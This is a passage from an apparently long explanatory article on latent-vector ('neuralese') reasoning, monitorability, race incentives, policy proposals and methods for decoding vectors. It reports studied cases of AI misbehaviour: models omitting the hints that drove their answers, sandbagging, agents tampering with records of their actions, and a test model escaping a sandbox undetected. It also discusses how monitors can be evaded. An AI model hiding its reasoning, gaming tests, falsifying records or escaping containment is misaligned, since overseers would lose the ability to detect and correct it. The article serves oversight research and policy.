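| Value | A model that can use both vectors and text can do everything a text model can | Companies and customers use the notes to fix problems; the notes also help with safety |

The point about capability in the last row is correct but doesn't account for the compute needed for training. Given unlimited training, a model that can also use vectors would never do worse than a text-only model, because it could always fall back on text. But a company has a limited budget, and the compute it uses to teach a model to use vectors could have improved the text model instead.

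Making a model deeper lengthens each training step, and extra chips cannot remove that delay. Training runs rarely last more than six months, because companies want to use the latest hardware and methods. If a batch of data takes 10 seconds, a 180-day run can process about 1.56 million batches. If a model is four times as deep and each batch takes 40 seconds, the same run can process only about 389,000. Larger batches help up to a point, after which returns diminish sharply. The deeper model therefore has to learn more from each example to outperform the shallower one.

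The comparison with people is weak evidence for either side, as the post acknowledges. Albert Einstein wrote that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking, but what suits a human brain may not suit a network trained on text. For both people and networks, though, separate symbols are easier to correct than continuous signals.

Since the post appeared, looped models have grown larger and training with full-bandwidth feedback has become more efficient, so the track record now favours vectors somewhat more than it did. The commercial and safety arguments for readable reasoning still apply, but according to the post, companies probably wouldn't keep reasoning readable for long if neuralese made models much more capable. One commenter predicts that every company, including Anthropic, would adopt neuralese once the immediate problems with behaviour were under control.

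Forecasts vary with the question. One prediction market gave a 47% chance that the first transformative AI systems would primarily use text. The post's author was undecided, but thought this slightly more likely than the market did. A small play-money market, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, gave an 86% chance in November 2025 that a leading model would be trained this way by the end of 2030. But its creator planned to count any thinking that people cannot follow, probably including a mixture of text and images. This criterion is much easier to meet than one requiring long chains of vectors, and language drift alone might satisfy it.

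### The switch in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives the best-known account of how automated research could lead to neuralese. In its scenario, thousands of automated researchers at a fictional American company help produce several breakthroughs in March 2027. One is neuralese recurrence, which lets a model reason without writing its thoughts down. The scenario treats this as an advantage because a vector can hold far more information than a token, though models have so far learned to use little of that capacity.

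The forecast date is still three months away, but some of what the forecast describes already exists. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents now work more hours than people do. Human researchers have also published designs much like the predicted breakthrough, including full-bandwidth feedback, but those designs have brought modest gains in models of about a billion parameters.

Astra is the closest real case to this scenario. But if OpenAI's account of the model's limited depth is right, Astra has not switched to latent reasoning, and it still writes out long reasoning in text.

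### One large switch or many small ones

Developers would have more chances to notice a gradual loss of text than a sudden switch. Qwen3-235B, a large open model with 94 layers, performs about 470 heavy serial operations in a forward pass, or five per layer. A developer who ran all its layers in a loop would have to double the number of passes five times to exceed the 10,000-operation threshold in *13 Arguments*, and could stop to check the effects after each doubling. With full-bandwidth feedback, a model with only 24 layers would exceed it after 84 tokens. Those tokens would still be ordinary words, so developers reading them would get little warning.

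Even so, a company would know it was making such a change. Someone would have to propose it, pay for a large training run and rewrite the software that runs the model, and people could refuse at each stage.

Small efficiency gains involve no comparable decision. A length penalty removes some repeated checks, a better-pretrained model skips some arithmetic, and agents on the same machine start sharing caches. If each of twenty changes removes 10% of the remaining text, only 12% is left (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Some of the removed text would be padding, but the losses to monitoring could also add up. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad behaviour, and the company accepts any change that lowers that rate by no more than one percentage point. Twenty such changes could lower it to 75%. The company would notice the total loss only if it compared each new model with a fixed earlier one.

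Today's automated research is better suited to this second route. At OpenAI, people still make the large decisions, while agents write code, run experiments and handle more of the small decisions. The architecture searches also progressed by small revisions. About 78% of ASI-Arch's best later designs descended directly from designs in the first half of the search, and four of Liu and colleagues' agents developed the winning design by taking turns modifying one another's work. Agents working this way could remove text from a model's reasoning faster than people would, without any of them proposing to replace it.

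## What could keep reasoning and messages readable if that costs performance?

A developer can lose readable reasoning through many small changes without ever deciding to give it up. To keep it, someone has to turn down changes that would make a model faster or more capable. The performance given up to keep reasoning readable is called the *monitorability tax*.

### How large is the tax?

One way to express the tax is as the extra compute needed to reach the same performance:

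tax = (compute with readable reasoning ÷ compute with the best alternative) − 1

In the earlier example, replacing a 1,200-token chain of thought with 300 vectors cut the total from 1,300 passes to 400. If accuracy stayed the same, a company that kept the text would need 225% more passes (1,300 ÷ 400 − 1) for the same result. But nobody has published such a saving at equal accuracy in a large model. In most published tests, well-trained written reasoning still beats vectors, so a company that refuses vectors today probably gives up very little.

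The evidence for modest looping is better. *SMELT* estimates that its two-loop design saves 6.8% to 18% of training compute. By that estimate, a company that refused the design would need 7% to 22% more training compute than one that adopted it, though this much looping hides relatively little extra reasoning.

A developer can also use more compute to make reasoning easier to read with the models it already has. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, so the developer could replace a large model that writes short chains of thought with a smaller one that writes longer ones and does the job equally well. Suppose the large model has 70 billion parameters and writes 500 tokens, and the small one has 30 billion and writes 2,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, the large model needs 70 trillion operations and the small one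 needs 120 trillion, which is 71% more.

### Why a company might refuse to pay

Brad Smith of Microsoft describes AI development as a race that "is being run without rules", in a post quoted in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026). Such a race could remove readable reasoning even if every company would prefer to keep it, as a small example shows.

Suppose companies A and B each earn 10 points every half-year. If only one switches to vectors, it takes 3 points of business from the other because its model is cheaper. Each switch also causes accidents and lost trust that reduce each company's earnings by 2 points. The table gives A's result first.

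| | B keeps text | B switches to vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps text | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| A switches to vectors | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps text, A gets 11 points by switching and 10 by keeping text. If B switches, A gets 6 by switching and 5 by keeping text. The same is true for B, so each does better by switching, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both switch and get 6 points each, although they would have had 10 each if both had kept text.

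A company gains from switching only if the business it wins (3 points) is worth more than its own share of the damage (2 points). Readable notes also help engineers fix faults and customers work out why a model ignored them. If losing those benefits took away another 2 points, the company would keep the text out of self-interest. The table also leaves out damage to everyone else, which a company has less reason to count.

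Disclosure changes the companies' incentives because each can respond to what the other does. Suppose both promise to keep using text for as long as the other does, and both report their architectures every six months. A company that switches gains 1 point in the first half-year. Its rival then finds out and switches too, after which the first company earns 6 points instead of 10. If the switch stayed secret for three years, the company would gain 6 points before its rival responded, which might be enough to tempt managers who care mostly about the next few years.

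Secrecy can also start a race by mistake. If B wrongly believes that A has switched, B expects a payoff of 5 from keeping text and 6 from switching, so it switches. *an alien mind jakub pachocki warns us* interprets Pachocki's quick response to the reports about Astra's architecture as an attempt to prevent such a misunderstanding.

But disclosure may not be enough if the first company to switch gains a lasting lead, for instance because its models then speed up its own research. The threat of being copied would not deter that company, because its rivals would copy it too late to catch up. Disclosure could even make rivals hurry to switch too.

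A shared rule can change the payoffs by fining companies that switch. In the table, switching is always worth 1 point more than staying, so any expected fine above 1 point makes text the better choice for both companies. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 points, which is all that a company earns in half a year. If disclosure is reliable, a much smaller fine is enough. A rule that applied only to A would leave it with 5 points while B earned 11, so A would have good reason to oppose the rule or move.

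### Which measures bind anyone?

Of the measures companies and governments have put forward so far, only the European Union's has legal force. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks from those models. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies either way.

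A company that signs has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. The report must include information that affects how well safety measures work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. The report must also summarize any new architecture that substantially improves efficiency or capability. A signatory that switched to vectors would have to tell the AI Office. Neither the Act nor the code forbids the switch, although the AI Office could conclude that the company had not dealt with the added risk. The Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Rivals might still not learn of the switch, because companies do not have to publish the full reports.

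The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (27 January 2026) comes closest to an agreement among the companies, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum. It recommends that developers test monitorability and publish the results, use those results when choosing algorithms, data and architectures, and avoid training a model's reasoning notes to "look nice". It also recommends that they prefer architectures that need written notes for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internals.

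The brief does call for companies to give up a little performance. Its example is a change that a developer might reject because it would make a model slightly more capable but its notes much less legible. It gives no guidance on changes that would make a model much more capable. Two of the norms begin with "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. The brief is not binding, and a company could abandon readable reasoning for a large performance gain without contradicting it.

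Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) concentrates on disclosure. It has three parts:

1. Companies would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and outside evaluators would verify the reports. The suggested measure is opaque serial depth, which a company could give as a multiple of a known open model's depth to avoid revealing its design. Companies would also say whether their agents exchange vectors, keep shared memories in them or receive parts of each other's caches.
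2. Companies would share their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own tests and publish what they found, leaving out trade secrets.
3. Each company would publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability, along with a rough idea of how much research it devotes to architectures that could hide more reasoning.

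The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company never releases. This matters for the race because a company can most easily abandon an opaque design at the prototype stage, before it has built products around it. Evaluators might not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees, and giving them a way to report false statements to the evaluator, could be enough.

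Measuring depth would miss some of the losses, because better pretraining lets a model do more without writing, even if its architecture stays the same. Redwood Research therefore suggests a second measure, comparing a model's overall ability with its ability when it cannot write notes. If a new method raised ability without notes much more than earlier progress would predict, outsiders would have a warning. draganover similarly asks every leading developer to publish how its models' no-CoT horizons change as their perplexity falls, as OpenAI has already done.

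Microsoft has proposed the only outright ban. Its draft code of conduct prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, according to Scribner. The draft applies to the models Microsoft develops itself, Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. It is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It does not bind Microsoft while it remains a draft.

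The ban would also need a precise definition of hidden reasoning. Every language model does some reasoning in its hidden states, so a literal ban would rule out all of them. A limit on opaque depth would be easier to check. If only one company adopts the ban and its rivals switch, it ends up in A's position in the table. Microsoft's leaders seem to recognise this. Smith wants Congress to place legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities and to have the government evaluate advanced models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants leading companies to coordinate on safety, which he told Herrera (2026, *Microsoft AI chief*) would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

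In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki goes further than the industry brief. He wants companies' voluntary safety commitments to become widely mandated conditions for further development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he writes that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if needed. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. If regulators required that confidence, a company with unreadable models might have to stop development while its rivals continued, and readable reasoning would become a commercial advantage.

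No such requirement exists yet. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began working with developers on shared technical practices that could later become formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### Can training make notes more informative?

Laws and agreements would be easier to accept if engineers could lower the tax. One approach adds a final stage of training that rewards a model when its notes are informative about what it goes on to do. Bakker and Anwar, with two colleagues, measure this by *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the notes reduces uncertainty about the output:

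information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

Suppose a model solves half of its programming tasks properly and cheats on the other half. Before reading the model's notes on a task, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated, the same as for a coin toss. If the notes always show whether it cheated, they provide the full bit. If the observer can use them to judge correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the notes provide about 0.53. If the notes are the same in both cases, they provide no information about whether it cheated.

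This reward does not require anyone to label good and bad notes, and the training does not use a monitor. Training against a monitor carries a serious risk that the model will learn to satisfy the monitor without becoming more honest.

Bakker and Anwar's team tested the reward on three models whose notes had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its notes, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents that changed its behaviour. The reward made all three easier to monitor. It also helped models without this problem. Their notes became more relevant to the final answer, and monitors could better predict unsafe responses from them.

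However, notes can be informative without being understandable. If a model always writes "violet" before it cheats and "amber" before it solves a task properly, its notes provide the full bit, but only to a reader who knows the code. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract what the notes contain or may extract it and judge it badly. The paper also tests a reward for notes that help a particular monitor reach the right verdict. This reward is closer to what a developer wants, but training with it requires correct verdicts.

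Some of the damage comes from rewards that developers never meant to apply to the notes. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, this can happen even when a developer grades only the final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking notes as well. And because the answer depends on the notes before it, training can also reinforce notes that tend to lead to safe-looking answers. The paper tests a remedy for each problem. In its experiment, the remedies improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

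Another proposal would reduce how much a model can compute before each token. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests teaching a model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict, which is roughly the opposite of looping. This should leave the model less room for hidden reasoning and make it write more. It would also save some computation per token, though the longer text could cancel the saving. The paper describes expected effects and does not yet include results.

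None of these methods would help with a model that no longer writes its reasoning. Training can make a model's notes clearer or encourage it to write more of them, but if the model reasons through a thousand vectors before it answers, a developer has to work out what those vectors represent.

### Can people read the vectors?

The simplest method is to run a continuous thought through the model's own output layer, which turns it into token probabilities. If "391" is the most probable token after the first part of the pencil problem, the vector probably contains the product of 23 and 17.

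Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied the latent reasoning models Coconut and CODI. On logic problems, the models could almost always give the same answers without their latent vectors, so there was little reasoning in the vectors to read. When the vectors did matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode the expected solution steps in 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right. They then tried a method that does not need the solution in advance, and it found a reasoning trace that passed their checks for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

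These results are encouraging because the vectors usually held an ordinary solution rather than an unfamiliar form of reasoning. That may be because Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, and a model that developed its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning might be much harder to read. The method also worked worst on wrong answers, where a monitor would need it most. A failed translation can warn that an answer may be wrong, but it does not explain the error.

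Developers can also train a model's vectors to have explanations in words, as MUX does with a target for each vector and Discrete Latent Reasoning does with a decoder. Both methods depend on written examples. Training rewards a match between a vector and a sentence, but the sentence may still leave out some of what the vector does.

In a looped model, researchers can take a readout after every loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tried this with Huginn on arithmetic problems, tracking when the intermediate and final results became probable. If the model worked step by step, "391" should have become the most probable result first, then "343", then "49". The study found only limited evidence of such a sequence. What the hidden states seemed to contain also depended heavily on the layer examined and the conversion used.

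Even if a translation looks right, the vector may contain 391 without the model using it. A researcher can test this by changing the vector to encode 398. If the model uses that number, its answer should change from 49 to 50, because (398 − 48) ÷ 7 = 50. If the answer stays at 49, the model got it some other way.

The translation may also be incomplete. A vector with thousands of numbers could encode both 391 and a plan that the decoder never learned to express. Changing the 391 would not reveal the plan. Researchers can look for particular things, such as an intention to deceive, but they cannot easily show that the vector encodes nothing else.

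A third problem is that a powerful decoder can supply its own reasoning. If its input includes the question, it could work out 23 × 17 itself and write a convincing solution that has little to do with the vectors. Researchers can check for this by replacing the vectors with random ones or with vectors from a different problem. If the decoder still produces the right solution to the original question, it isn't translating the vectors.

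These checks are fairly easy in arithmetic, where researchers know which intermediate results to expect, but they have no list of the correct intermediate thoughts for designing a drug or managing a company. The Frontier Model Forum's brief concludes that methods for examining a model's internals could eventually replace or even outperform reading its written reasoning, but do not yet provide similar insight. Pachocki hopes to combine the two by training monitors with direct access to a model's internal computation. A company that expects this to work soon has less reason to sacrifice performance for readable text. If it gives up readable text before the tools exist, though, it will have only the model's behaviour to rely on.

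### Is written reasoning worth protecting?

The sceptics' first objection is that written reasoning often leaves out the real reason for an answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A monitor relying only on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

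The second objection is that readable reasoning is disappearing anyway. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) had already used 25 expert interviews to assess how several kinds of oversight were likely to change, so the decline itself did not surprise AISI.

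*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, gives some of the December figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the earlier models in AISI's tests. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their notes when told to, although keeping this up over tens of thousands of words was still difficult.

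If this continues, the same tax will help catch fewer harmful attempts. Suppose a monitor that sees only actions catches 80 of every 100 attempts, and one that also reads the notes catches 95, or 15 more. If models get better at reasoning silently and that gain falls to 5, the tax per extra attempt caught triples, even if the total tax stays the same. draganover says OpenAI and Anthropic are both already discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

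A third concern is that protecting the notes could rule out other safety methods, such as grading each step of a model's reasoning. Such grading might make the model safer, but it could also teach the model to write what graders like. The industry brief accepts that grading may prove to be the right choice even if it makes the notes less useful for monitoring.

The reply to the first objection is that a monitor does not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. Using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing about it. The industry brief claims less for monitoring than sceptics sometimes suggest, since it expects notes to help mainly with harms that require complex reasoning. It cites a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, whose title summarizes the result. *Monitoring Monitorability*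 also found that monitors with access to the notes did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

AISI also tested a monitor that could see models' actions but not their notes. It told the models to try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

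The results weaken the argument that companies could safely give up the notes and watch behaviour instead, because behaviour monitoring is also getting worse. However, the results do not show how many more escapes a monitor would have caught by reading the notes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

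Readable notes also help people learn what to look for. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, comes from reading written reasoning. The test score alone would look like a lack of ability. OpenAI has found its own agents trying to tamper with records of what they did, and their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. Even if monitors eventually rely on vectors, researchers will need known examples of bad intentions to train and test those monitors, and readable notes are one of the few sources of such examples.

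O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine legal accountability. After an accident, a court or regulator may need to know whether a system made a mistake or pursued a goal that its operator had forbidden. The notes are imperfect evidence, but courts often work with imperfect evidence. In *Red Alert*, Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of the AI industry, similarly calls chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but still opposes making models harder to monitor.

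How much overhead a company should accept to keep readable notes therefore depends on what the notes still reveal and what could replace them. The sceptics have a strong case against relying on notes alone, and against accepting a 225% overhead for notes that a model hardly needs. Their case for giving up notes to avoid an overhead of 10% or 20% is weaker, as long as monitors that see only actions miss more and nobody can reliably translate vectors into text. A company that keeps text can still switch if vectors later prove much better or become readable. Switching back would be harder, because the company would have to retrain its models, rebuild the software that runs them and accept lower performance than its customers were used to.
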